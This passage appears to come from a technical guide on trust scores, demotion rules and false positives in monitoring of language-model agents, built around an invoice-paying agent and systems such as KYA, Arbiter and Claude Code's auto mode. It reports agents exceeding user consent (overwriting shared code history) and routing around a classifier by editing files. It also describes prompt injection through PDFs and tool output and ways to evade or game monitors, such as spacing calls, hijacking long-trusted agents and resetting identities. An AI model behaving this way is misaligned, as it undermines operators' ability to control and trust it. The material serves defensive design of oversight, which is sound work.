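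The plain formula gives last year's outcomes as much weight as yesterday's. As ElSalamouny (2009) explains, it assumes that a party's chance of behaving well never changes, which is false for an agent that someone has just compromised. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both totals by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome:

r = λ × (previous r) + new good outcome

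s = λ × (previous s) + new bad outcome

If λ is 0.9, an outcome loses half its weight after about seven more outcomes. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026), a design for groups of language-model agents, also multiplies each failure by a penalty, which is 3 in its worked example. The table applies these options to an agent that has 20 good runs, then two bad ones, then only good ones.

| Point in the history | Nothing forgotten (λ = 1) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.9, each failure counts three times |
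|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 good runs | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| After one bad run | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| After a second bad run | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 5 good runs later | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 10 good runs later | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 20 good runs later | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Forgetting matters most when an agent with a long good record starts producing bad outcomes. After 25 good outcomes, it takes 26 bad ones to bring the score below 0.5 if nothing is forgotten, but only seven if λ is 0.9. Forgetting also caps the score at about 0.92 when λ is 0.9, even for a perfect agent, so an operator who required 0.95 for payments would block every agent from making them.

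### Trust that can only fall

Under a one-way rule, trust can fall during a session but cannot rise until the next one. Biba's low-water-mark rule works this way for programs that read untrusted data. An operator can apply the same idea to behaviour by giving each kind of event a ceiling:

trust = min(current trust, ceiling for the event)

Suppose the invoice agent starts each run at trust level 3. A call to an unapproved tool caps its trust at 2, and an attempt to reach another company's data caps it at 0. One unapproved call takes the agent to level 2, and eleven more do not lower it further. An attacker who controls the agent cannot regain level 3 by paying a few legitimate invoices.

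AIRGuard, by Qin and colleagues, treats permissions similarly. The authority for a single step can be narrower than that for the whole task, but never broader.

A one-way rule, which lets trust fall but not rise within a session, has a weakness in how it depends on when the session ends. An agent that works in one session for a month keeps every reduction, including the mistaken ones, while one that can start a new session whenever it likes gets its trust back at once. The operator therefore has to control who may start a session and check any memory that passes from one to the next.

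### Stepped demotion in Arbiter

Arbiter, a firewall that checks agents' tool calls, has four trust levels: Trusted, Verified, Basic and Untrusted. According to *Drift Detection*, a page of its documentation, each session has a purpose stated in words, which Arbiter uses keywords to class as reading, writing or administration. Arbiter flags any tool call that goes beyond that class. Five flags lower the agent's trust by one level and reset the counter, so fifteen flags take an agent from Trusted to Untrusted. Each demotion takes effect immediately, and only an operator can restore a level.

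How Arbiter treats the invoice agent depends heavily on how its task is worded. If the session declares "read today's invoices and pay them", Arbiter finds the keyword "read" and no keyword for writing, so it expects only reading. It then flags each payment if the payment tool's name marks it as a writing tool. At 16 invoices an hour, the agent would be Untrusted in under an hour. If the session instead declares "pay today's invoices", which contains none of the default keywords, Arbiter runs no anomaly detection. Operators can add their own keywords.

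By default, Arbiter logs anomalies and lets the calls proceed, so operators can learn their agents' habits without interrupting work. The documentation describes how flags accumulate but lists no exception for this mode. If the flags count, a poorly chosen keyword could leave an agent at a lower trust level by the end of its trial period.

### KYA's running score

KYA uses points instead of levels. Quadri starts every agent at 50 out of 100 and deducts points for each kind of misbehaviour. A score below 40 is "risky", and a score below 15 is "blocked".

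| Event | Points lost | Events until "risky" | Events until "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call refused because of the caller's role | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Call to a tool outside the approved list | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Data leak | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Attempt to reach another customer's data | 15 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the company replaces the tool that the invoice agent uses to look up suppliers but forgets to update the approved list. The agent calls the new tool once for each invoice, as its developers intended. Each call is harmless but lowers the agent's score by 3 points. If the score does not recover between calls, twelve calls reduce it from 50 to 14, and KYA classes the agent as blocked. At 16 invoices an hour, this takes 45 minutes.

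Quadri reports a simulation in which a compromised agent passed harmful influence to the agent coordinating it. The coordinator became "risky" at the 4th malicious call and "blocked" at the 12th. The score cannot distinguish this attack from the outdated list, because it drops by 3 twelve times in both cases.

The harmless calls could lower the agent's trust score even faster if one event counts more than once. In one of Quadri's scenarios, a call to an unlisted tool produces both an out-of-scope signal and a refusal. If KYA deducted points for both, the agent would lose 5 points per call and be blocked at the eighth call.

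Giving repeated events less weight would help. KYA's separate runtime score does this with a logarithm, so twelve events of one kind count as about 3.7, but the trust score deducts the full amount each time. A person reading the log would also notice that all twelve calls went to the same new tool.

Quadri says that scores recover with time but gives no rate. If the agent regained 3 points between calls, the outdated list would never block it. But an attacker who waited as long between calls could keep making them indefinitely.

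Time has the opposite effect in the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source system from Microsoft, where an agent's trust score falls unless it receives positive signals. This is appropriate for an abandoned agent that an outsider might start. But it unfairly penalizes an agent that prepares tax statements every January, which would begin its one important job after losing trust for eleven months.

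### Should trust be slower to regain than to lose?

Most of these designs lower trust faster than they restore it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for controlling what agents may see and do, demotes an agent after a single violation but promotes one only when its Beta score passes a threshold such as 0.98. From a neutral start, an agent needs 49 good outcomes in a row to pass 0.98, and with one failure on record it needs 98.

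Probability gives some support for lowering trust faster than restoring it. A compromised agent behaves normally most of the time, so one normal run is only weak evidence that the agent is healthy. In the earlier example, an unusual hour had a likelihood ratio of 20 and a normal hour 0.81. If runs are independent, it takes about 14 runs at normal hours to cancel one at an unusual hour.

An adversary may also behave well on purpose. *DynaTrust* (2026) is a defence against sleeper agents, which act normally until something triggers them. It collapses trust in an agent after a single confirmed malicious action and restores that trust only after a long series of good interactions, so a sleeper cannot quickly regain its influence.

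Jøsang and Ismail describe a case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

An agent can build a good record much faster than a trader can. The invoice agent could collect 98 good outcomes in about six hours. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each outcome by the value of the transaction, so that many small honest payments do not earn an agent enough trust to make one large fraudulent payment.

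Making a trust score stable can also slow demotion. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system that several agents share, starts each agent at 1.0 and blocks it from writing or deleting below 0.3. An anomalous burst of activity lowers the score by 0.025 at first, but every change shrinks as the agent's record grows. A new agent would lose its write access after 33 bursts in a row. An agent at 1.0 with 1,000 earlier signals would lose it only after about 355, so an attacker would do better to take over an old agent than a new one.

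The main objection to slow recovery is that it turns noise into a permanent penalty. Under the rule in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, trust settles at

ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of good outcomes and ω is the penalty for failures. With ω at 3, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. If the other 10% are false alarms, the agent stays at 0.75 for as long as they continue, although nothing is wrong with it. Arbiter's rule is harsher still, because the agent never recovers without an operator. If Arbiter wrongly flagged one call in 1,000, the invoice agent, which makes 2,800 payment-system calls a week, would go from Trusted to Untrusted in just over five weeks.

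Distrust can also cause failures. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied how language-model agents divide a limited budget between checking a partner's work and doing the task. The agent that never came to trust its partner lost in every scenario that tested the agents with adversity. The penalty for indecision, rather than misplaced trust, caused 99% of its failures. The study used a game with its own penalties, so the figure is weak evidence of how much checking a payment agent needs.

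In the same experiments, two failures close together kept the agents suspicious for far longer than two failures spread apart, even though the spread-out pattern included a more recent failure. A Beta score with a forgetting factor would keep trust low for longer after the spread-out failures, because it weights each failure only by its age. It is unclear which is better. A cluster may be an attack in progress or a single fault, like the outdated tool list, that the software counts several times.

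Finally, a harsh rule gives an agent's owner a reason to discard the agent's record. Jøsang and Ismail note that traders can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. Their system does not prevent this, and they assume that nobody can change identity. Creating a new identity for an agent is easy, and under KYA an agent with 14 points would be better off as a newcomer with 50.

A low starting score reduces the temptation. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* puts new agents in the 500–699 tier of a 1,000-point scale and associates access to sensitive data with scores of 700 or more. But an honest new invoice agent might have to wait before it could do its job.

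Another remedy is to link the new identity to the old one. KYA can record which agent another was copied from, and when the original's static risk score rises, it adds 8 points to the scores of direct copies and 4 to the scores of their copies. But recording the original is optional, and Quadri describes no similar inheritance for the running trust score. A replacement also shouldn't inherit a bad record if the company has found and fixed the fault, because the old score applies to software that no longer runs.

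### When a sub-agent misbehaves

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose the invoice agent becomes an orchestrator and hands each PDF to a sub-agent, and one sub-agent obeys an injected instruction. The company has to decide whose trust score to lower.

KYA deducts the points from the orchestrator. Quadri's reason is that a compromised sub-agent can influence an orchestrator that does nothing suspicious itself. He cites research in which attacks that spread between agents this way succeeded 40% to 78% of the time. Deducting the points from the orchestrator also stops it from avoiding penalties by giving risky work to disposable sub-agents.

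Quadri's account is inconsistent about whether a faulty sub-agent loses points along with its orchestrator. In one passage only the orchestrator loses points, while in a worked scenario both do. If several orchestrators share a faulty sub-agent and its score doesn't change, the next orchestrator to use it gets no warning.

Deducting points from the orchestrator for its sub-agents' actions can also be unfair. If twelve sub-agents each make one harmless call to an unlisted tool, the orchestrator ends up with 14 points, although no sub-agent would have lost more than 3. The larger the team, the faster false alarms lower the orchestrator's score. An operator could avoid this by dividing the deductions by the number of sub-agents, but one bad sub-agent could then go unnoticed in a large team.

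Limiting what sub-agents can do makes the question of blame less urgent. In Microsoft's toolkit, a sub-agent's permissions cannot exceed its parent's (Microsoft, 2026). For the invoice agent, the company could go further and give the PDF readers no access to payments.

### Graded responses and human review

A lower trust score has no effect until the operator sets a response to it. The mildest response is to record what happened, and the most severe is to stop the agent.

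| Response | Effect on the invoice agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The payment goes through and leaves a record | Nobody may see the record until the money has gone |
| Ask a person | The payment waits for approval | Staff may approve without looking |
| Restrict tools | The agent can read invoices but not pay them | Somebody else has to make the payments |
| Suspend | The agent stops | Harmless work stops too |

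Real systems offer different sets of responses. AIRGuard can allow an action, allow it with an audit, ask the user, inspect the action first, run it in a sandbox, quarantine it or block it. When an agent departs from its declared plan, Microsoft's toolkit can log the departure, deny the action or apply a "soft-block", which lets the action proceed but lowers the trust score and sends an alert. A soft-block is reasonable for an unexpected read, but it would let a fraudulent payment through. For more drastic cases, the toolkit has a kill switch that terminates an agent and privilege levels modelled on those of a computer processor, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*.

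A person may then have to decide whether the software was right. In Entra ID Protection, Microsoft gives administrators four actions for a flagged agent:

- **Confirm compromise** sets the agent's risk level to high. This blocks the agent if the company has a policy of blocking at high risk.
- **Confirm safe** sets the risk level to none and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity.
- **Dismiss risk** says that the risk no longer matters, but the system should go on flagging similar activity.
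- **Disable** prevents the agent from signing in anywhere.

"Confirm safe" and "dismiss risk" both clear the agent, but they affect later alerts differently. Suppose the invoice agent signs in 300 times one night to work through a backlog, and Entra flags the spike. The spike was real but the work was legitimate, which Microsoft calls a benign true positive, so the administrator should dismiss the risk. If the administrator chose "confirm safe" instead, Entra might not flag a thief who signed in 300 times the following month. "Confirm safe" is the better choice when the alert was a mistake, for example if Entra flagged a database that the agent has always used for its job.

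Reviewers also need to see earlier decisions. Microsoft keeps risk detections for up to 90 days, so an administrator who reviews the tax-statement run in January cannot see the previous January's alert unless the company exported it.

### Should past misbehaviour affect the next decision?

Quadri keeps KYA's runtime score out of the controls that approve actions to avoid the loop in the Agent Control Protocol, where one denial leads to the next. An agent whose action KYA has just denied can therefore still pay an ordinary invoice a minute later.

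AIRGuard lets its record of earlier steps affect later decisions because some attacks consist of steps that are harmless on their own. Judging each action alone would also give an attacker unlimited attempts at the same goal.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the software keeps facts about the agent separate from its own verdicts. For example, the software can use the fact that the agent has read a password file without creating a feedback loop. A refused call, however, partly reflects the software's own judgment. AIRGuard's record includes blocked attempts, which show what the agent was trying to do, but a wrongly blocked attempt could also make later decisions stricter.

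KYA's published software does not consistently follow Quadri's principle. Its download page, *veldt-kya*, includes an example that automatically refuses a sensitive action if the agent's trust score is below 45. A new agent has 50 points, so two calls to an unlisted tool would be enough to trigger a refusal. The package also deducts 1 point when it detects an attack in the agent's input, even if the agent refused to cooperate. Someone could therefore email the invoice agent six crude attacks and, without deceiving it, lower its score to 44 and stop its payments.

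## What false positives cost

When monitoring software wrongly suspends the invoice agent, suppliers wait for their money and someone has to investigate. One such mistake does little harm compared with a fraudulent payment. But attacks are rare and legitimate runs are common, so the software may wrongly suspend the agent a hundred times for every attack it catches.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, then 100 people in a million are ill. The test is positive for 99 of them, but also for 9,999 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how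 rare the disease is.

Axelsson then imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produce a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, which gives a base rate of 20 in a million. The precision of the alarms is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
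|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers a detector's precision only slightly, but raising a hundred times as many false alarms makes it almost useless. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is how well a system suppresses false alarms, not how well it recognises intrusions. He found that the anomaly detectors in published tests raised false alarms at least ten times too often, though a few other detectors came close to an acceptable rate.

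He acknowledged limits to this argument. His figures for anomaly detection came from a single study, and he called his assumed probabilities subjective. He also counted each attack as one event, which suits a sudden break-in better than weeks of account misuse, when the software has many chances to detect the thief. He thought that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

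Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, one of which is compromised. The monitoring software detects 90% of compromised runs and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. On an average day it raises about 100 false alerts and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 25 hours of work a day, and the company catches the attack on nine days out of ten.

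Detecting every attack would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could flag no more than one healthy run in about 11,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 healthy runs with no false alarms. This company has that many in four days, but tests of agent monitors with 50 or 80 healthy runs are far too small.

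### When a response is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't settle whether to act on an alert, because a cheap response can be worthwhile even if it is usually unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is compromised, C_false the cost of acting against a healthy agent, and C_miss the loss from leaving a compromised one alone. The expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) × C_false

not acting: p × C_miss

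Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The invented figures below apply this rule to two responses.

| Response | Cost if the agent is healthy | Loss if the company does not respond to an attack | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a detailed log of the run | $0.10 | $1,000 of extra investigation | 0.01% |
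| Suspend the agent overnight | $2,000 | $50,000 in fraudulent payments | 3.8% |

At the company with 10,000 runs a day, a run that triggers an alert has a 0.9% chance of being compromised. That easily justifies the log entry. Suspending the agent at every alert would cost about $200,000 a day in needless interruptions but prevent an average loss of $45,000.

C_miss covers only the loss the response would prevent. If half the money has gone before the suspension takes effect, C_miss falls to $25,000 and the threshold rises to 7.4%. A slow alert therefore needs to be more reliable than a fast one to justify the same response.

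Under this rule, double counting can lead the company to suspend a healthy agent. In the backlog example, the correct probability that the night run was compromised was about 0.5%, below the 3.8% threshold, but software that counted the backlog twice put it at 29%. If the run's speed of 90 calls an hour put $500,000 at risk, however, the threshold would fall to 0.4%, and the company should suspend the agent even at the correct probability.

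The formula needs a calibrated probability, so the company can't use a risk score of 80 in it directly. It also treats each alert separately, so it leaves out how one false alarm affects people's response to the next.

### Working with a low base rate

Behavioural monitoring may still work when 99 alerts in 100 are wrong if the company uses more than one signal or doesn't give every alert the same expensive response.

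Combining signals can remove most false alerts. Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates and responds only when both raise an alert. If their errors are independent, false alerts fall from 100 a day to one, and true alerts fall from 0.9 a day to 0.81. Precision rises to 45%, but the company misses 19% of attacks instead of 10%. The gain is much smaller if the errors overlap. For example, if a tenth of the first detector's false alerts also set off the second, ten false alerts a day remain and precision is 7.5%.

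**Checking fewer runs** has a similar effect. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs change a supplier's bank details, and the compromised run is among them. Checking only those 100 with the original detector produces about one false alert a day and a precision of 48%. However, the detector would miss any attack that doesn't change bank details.

**A cheap second check** can help decide whether an alert needs an expensive response. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests an automated approver for coding agents' commands. The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, and the approver receives a short report on what it changed there. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and the model calls cost $0.019 per task. If checking an alert cost the same, the company could review all 101 daily alerts for about $2 and pass only the doubtful ones to staff.

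A fixed restriction, such as the rule that staff must confirm every change to bank details, doesn't depend on the base rate. Nearly all the changes it delays will be legitimate, but the extra work is predictable, at about one confirmation a day.

False alerts can be useful. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, re-examines Axelsson's argument and calls for analysing false positives as deeply as true ones. If 60 of the company's 100 daily false alerts come from a clock that nobody adjusted for summer time, correcting the clock removes all 60 without making attacks harder to detect.

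### Reviewers who stop looking

In 2000, Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff can tolerate, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. He also repeated old advice to burglars to break in during a building's normal operation, when guards are used to false alarms and may ignore a real one.

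Coding agents have since provided more direct evidence. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Each unnecessary request works like a false alert, because a person has to stop and consider something harmless. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

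Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when a request seemed worth their attention.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a special environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

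The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may understate how well people review commands that could hurt them. Anthropic also ran the study to support a decision to make auto mode the default. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were the same at the start. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

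Anthropic compared sessions from everyday use that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Review is worth less when reviewers are inattentive. Suppose reviewing a payment takes $5 of a clerk's time and a fraudulent payment costs $50,000. If the clerk stopped every fraud, review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud was above 0.01%. A clerk who stops only 13.6% of frauds saves an average of $6,800 per fraudulent payment, which raises the threshold to 0.07%. That is still low, so a company that considered each request separately might send the clerk almost everything. But by the fiftieth request the clerk may be stopping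 only 5% of frauds, so the cost of an unnecessary request includes the later frauds it makes the clerk more likely to approve.

### Injection classifiers that block ordinary work

*Parallax* (2026) tests a security system for agents on 50 ordinary actions, such as writing files, installing software and sending email. In its strictest configuration, the system blocked 18 of them. An injection classifier caused 14 of these errors, labeling each harmless action an injection with a confidence of 1.00.

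The paper attributes the errors to a mismatch between training and use. The classifier was trained to recognise hostile passages of text, but in this configuration it was also applied to the contents of tool calls. An agent's outgoing email can look like an instruction because it often addresses someone and asks for something. A company also shouldn't put a classifier's output straight into the cost formula, because the confidence of 1.00, taken literally, would justify any response, including suspension.

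By default, the system sends the kinds of action that confuse the classifier to a second evaluator, which considers their context. With this setup, it blocked none of the 50 actions. In a sample that small, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the researchers chose the actions themselves.

Simple volume rules can over-block too. In a stress test in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a monitoring rule flagged any source that made at least 60 requests a minute. The test program sent about 250 a second, so the rule flagged harmless samples, adding false positives even though it measured the rate correctly. A company that load-tests its own agents, or lets them clear a queue at full speed, would get the same result.

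### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most permission requests in Claude Code with an automated decision. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review. A language model classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier, and the results of tool calls, which might contain injected instructions.

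The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic published the following error rates in 2026.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
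| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its authority | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would stop 850, and the second would clear 810 of them. This design makes sense because a second look takes little effort, so weak suspicion is enough to justify one, while a block disrupts the work and requires more evidence. However, the second stage also clears some dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

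In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic reports that it found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

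Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then for every 1,000 actions, auto mode blocks an average of about four safe ones and 0.83 dangerous ones, so about five blocks in six are wrong. Anthropic limits the damage by telling the agent why an action was blocked and having it look for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry.

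False positives do more harm when they come close together. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended. Errors are unlikely to be random, because an agent that cannot run a legitimate command will probably try a similar one, which the classifier may refuse for the same reason. If errors were random, at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen.

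Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Before the August change, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings.

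The August post gave no new false-positive rate. It reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block, and presented this as evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". Mistaken blocks could also produce this figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's outdated computing job when other people had jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

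| Actions counted | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier. For instance, when the usual command for deleting a stored item was missing, the agent removed the item by editing the file that listed it. Auto mode allowed the edit because the file was in the project folder.

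These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they warn against comparing their rates with those from ordinary work. They used a language model to label the actions, and a human reviewer agreed with 44 of the 50 labels checked. But their results show that a company cannot assume a rate of 0.4% for its own agents. An agent that manages shared databases may face far more borderline decisions than a developer's assistant.

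The classifier was also stricter in high-impact environments, where mistakes would do more harm. It blocked 35% of safe actions there, compared with 9% in low-impact environments, and allowed 75% of unsafe actions, compared with 88%. Being stricter makes sense when a miss would do more harm, but in this case it added many false positives and prevented relatively few misses.

*Shall We Approve?* describes two harmful commands that auto mode allowed. The user had asked for exactly these commands, but one ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. The wording of the commands gave little reason to block them, but a trial run in a sandbox exposed the damage. Such evidence can reduce misses without lowering the threshold for blocking other commands.

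### The Agent Control Protocol's experiments

Claude Code's auto mode evaluates each action mainly on its content. The Agent Control Protocol, the points system described earlier, also counts how often an agent has made similar requests. Fernandez tested what this adds by sending 500 transfer requests from one agent. Each request scored 35 points on its own, below the limit of 39 for automatic approval. A version of the software without memory approved all 500.

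The version with memory approved the first two requests. From the third, repetition added 15 points to the score, so the software referred the next eight requests to a person. At the eleventh, the high request rate added 20 more, bringing the score to 70, and the software denied that request and the next two. Three denials trigger a cooldown, during which the software refuses everything the agent asks for, so it blocked the remaining 487 requests.

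The experiment shows that the protocol limits repetition, but gives no evidence that it can distinguish harmful repetition from useful repetition. Fernandez presents the result as a success because the software recognised a pattern that no single request revealed, but nothing in the experiment identifies the 500 transfers as an attack. If they were a company's payroll, two employees would be paid on time, eight would be paid only if a person approved, and 490 would not be paid.

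The test used one fixed timestamp, so all the requests appeared to arrive at the same moment and the cooldown never expired. A real payroll would be spread over some time, but under the experiment's rules, a third similar transfer within five minutes would still need a person's approval. Paying 500 salaries without needing approval, at two every five minutes, would take nearly 21 hours.

The result also depends on which requests the protocol treats as similar. The current version groups them by agent, type of action and resource. If the company registers its payroll account as the resource, all 500 payments are counted together. If it registers each employee's account separately, each payment starts a new count and the software approves all of them. It would then also approve 500 payments to 500 fraudulent accounts, if each scored 35.

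An earlier version counted all of an agent's requests together. Fernandez had an agent read public data 11 times and then request a transfer from a sensitive account. The reads were harmless and each scored zero, but they raised the agent's overall request rate. That added 20 points to the transfer's usual 50, and the software denied it. The invoice agent might be denied for the same reason after looking up 11 suppliers in a minute.

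With separate counts for each kind of request, the transfer scored 50 again and went to a person. Eleven repeated requests of one kind still led to a denial. The record of past denials and the cooldown still apply to the whole agent, so the correction is only partial.

A five-turn demonstration used an agent running on DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small language model. The agent's weather tool returned text containing an injected instruction to transfer money to an attacker.

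| Turn | Request | Source of the request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the weather in Madrid | User | Approved |
| 2 | Transfer 9,999 to the attacker | Injected instruction | Denied |
| 3 | Look up the weather in Barcelona | User | Approved |
| 4 | Transfer 9,999 to the attacker | Injected instruction | Denied |
| 5 | Transfer $50 to the user's savings | User | Denied, and the agent locked for 300 seconds |

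The protocol stopped both fraudulent transfers without having to recognise the injection. It also refused the honest transfer because its score doesn't account for the amount or the payee, and all three transfers scored 80. The third denial triggered the cooldown, which locked the agent. An outsider's text had caused two of the three denials.

Fernandez explains that the demonstration put every account in the most restricted class. In practice, he says, a savings account would be classed only as sensitive, and the $50 transfer would score 50 and go to a person. This would prevent the refusal, but only if the company had classified its accounts correctly before the attack.

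In another experiment, the effects of an attack outlasted the cooldown. An agent with four tools made ten legitimate requests, and the software denied one of them, a transfer. An injected instruction then caused two more denials, which locked the whole agent and blocked its next six requests. An hour later the cooldown had ended, but the three denials, including the one for the legitimate transfer, still added 15 points to every request. These points last for 24 hours. Weather and profile look-ups stayed below the approval limit, but a system audit, which had earlier needed a person's approval, now scored 75 and could not run even with approval.

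Fernandez nevertheless reports a false-denial rate of zero, based on two tests. In the first, he took 20 requests and checked whether four other settings would deny any that the default settings approved. The default settings approved only six, so the sample was very small. The result was also certain in advance, because the approved requests scored 39 or less and the strictest setting lowered the limits by only ten points, which left the limit for denial at about 60.

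This test could not detect when the default settings denied a legitimate request, because it treated the default decisions as correct. It also did not count requests that moved from approval to human review, even though those are the ones that wear reviewers out.

His second test covered the hour after the injection attack. He counts no false denials because the low-risk look-ups still worked, and he describes the refusal of the audit as intentional tightening. That may be reasonable after an attack, but if the audit was legitimate, somebody still had to do without it, and the company should count that loss whatever the designer intended. The analysis also leaves out the $50 transfer and the denial caused by harmless reads, which his paper calls a false denial.

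### Loosened rules and deliberate lockouts

People who get too many false positives often remove the control that causes them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that automatically approve some commands. Most of those rules covered programs that can run almost any code, so the rules removed much of the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because repeated permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

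Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs. They apply again when the user switches to another mode, so a rule someone wrote to save time on one project can remove a safeguard on the next.

After a failed payroll, a company might raise the Agent Control Protocol's limits for every request, even though only one batch had caused trouble. In Fernandez's set of 20 requests, the software denied or sent to a person 70% of them under the original limits and 60% after the limits were raised by ten points. The company could instead make an exception only for a batch with a fixed list of payees and amounts that the finance director has approved. This would let the salaries through without relaxing the checks on other payments.

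Some attacks aim to cause false positives. An outsider who can't persuade the invoice agent to send money may still be able to stop it from paying anyone. Under the Agent Control Protocol, three denied requests within ten minutes lock the agent for five minutes. The earlier denials may still count when the lock ends, so a single new one could trigger another lock. A competitor could delay a company's payments just by repeatedly sending documents that lead the agent to attempt forbidden transfers.

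A longer cooldown contains a compromised agent better, but it also lets an outsider who triggers it on purpose cause more disruption with each attempt. Fernandez advises companies to choose the length according to the threat they face. The software can also isolate a PDF after the first forbidden transfer that follows it, then restart the agent without that PDF or anything saved from it, so that the agent can go back to paying other suppliers. This works only if the log shows which document came before the transfer. If the agent read 30 PDFs in the same run, the company may have to isolate all 30, which would delay payment to 29 honest suppliers.
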